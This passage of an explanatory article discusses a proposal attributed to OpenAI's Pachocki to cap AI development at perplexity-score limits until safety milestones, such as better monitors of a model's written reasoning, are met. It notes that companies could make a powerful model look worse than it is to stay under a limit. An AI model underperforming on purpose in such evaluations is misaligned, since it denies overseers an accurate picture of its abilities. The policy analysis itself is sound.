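| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The numbers are low because the test text is OpenAI's own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. Small changes in the score went with large differences in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain score until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

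A limit like this has an advantage over a waiting period because it would hold no matter how much of the research AI was doing. Developers can also often predict a large model's perplexity from smaller ones, so they could know before an expensive training run that the model would break the limit.

A limit based on perplexity would also leave a large gap. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later training and reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A company that reached the limit could keep advancing by other means, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to base limits on "other measurements" too.

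Companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Rivals can't repeat OpenAI's test, because the code is private. Microsoft's AI chief raised the problem of comparability, and researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An independent evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text. Companies normally want high marks on a benchmark, but a limit would give them a reason to make a powerful model look worse than it was, so the evaluator would have to watch for this kind of cheating.

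The graph is also a weak guide to when a takeoff begins. Perplexity fell steeply in 2026, and outsiders who saw the graph without its footnote could easily have mistaken this for AI speeding up its own development. In the footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in computing power and only a smaller part to automation, although he says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Outsiders have no evidence for this explanation beyond OpenAI's own statement.

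The publication was still a substantial, voluntary disclosure. Thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared "More than Anthropic did!" The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic let METR see far more than one graph. But outsiders could read OpenAI's figures themselves, and they still can't see much of what persuaded METR. Pachocki's proposal doesn't yet commit anyone to stopping, because he named neither a first limit nor a date for agreeing on one.
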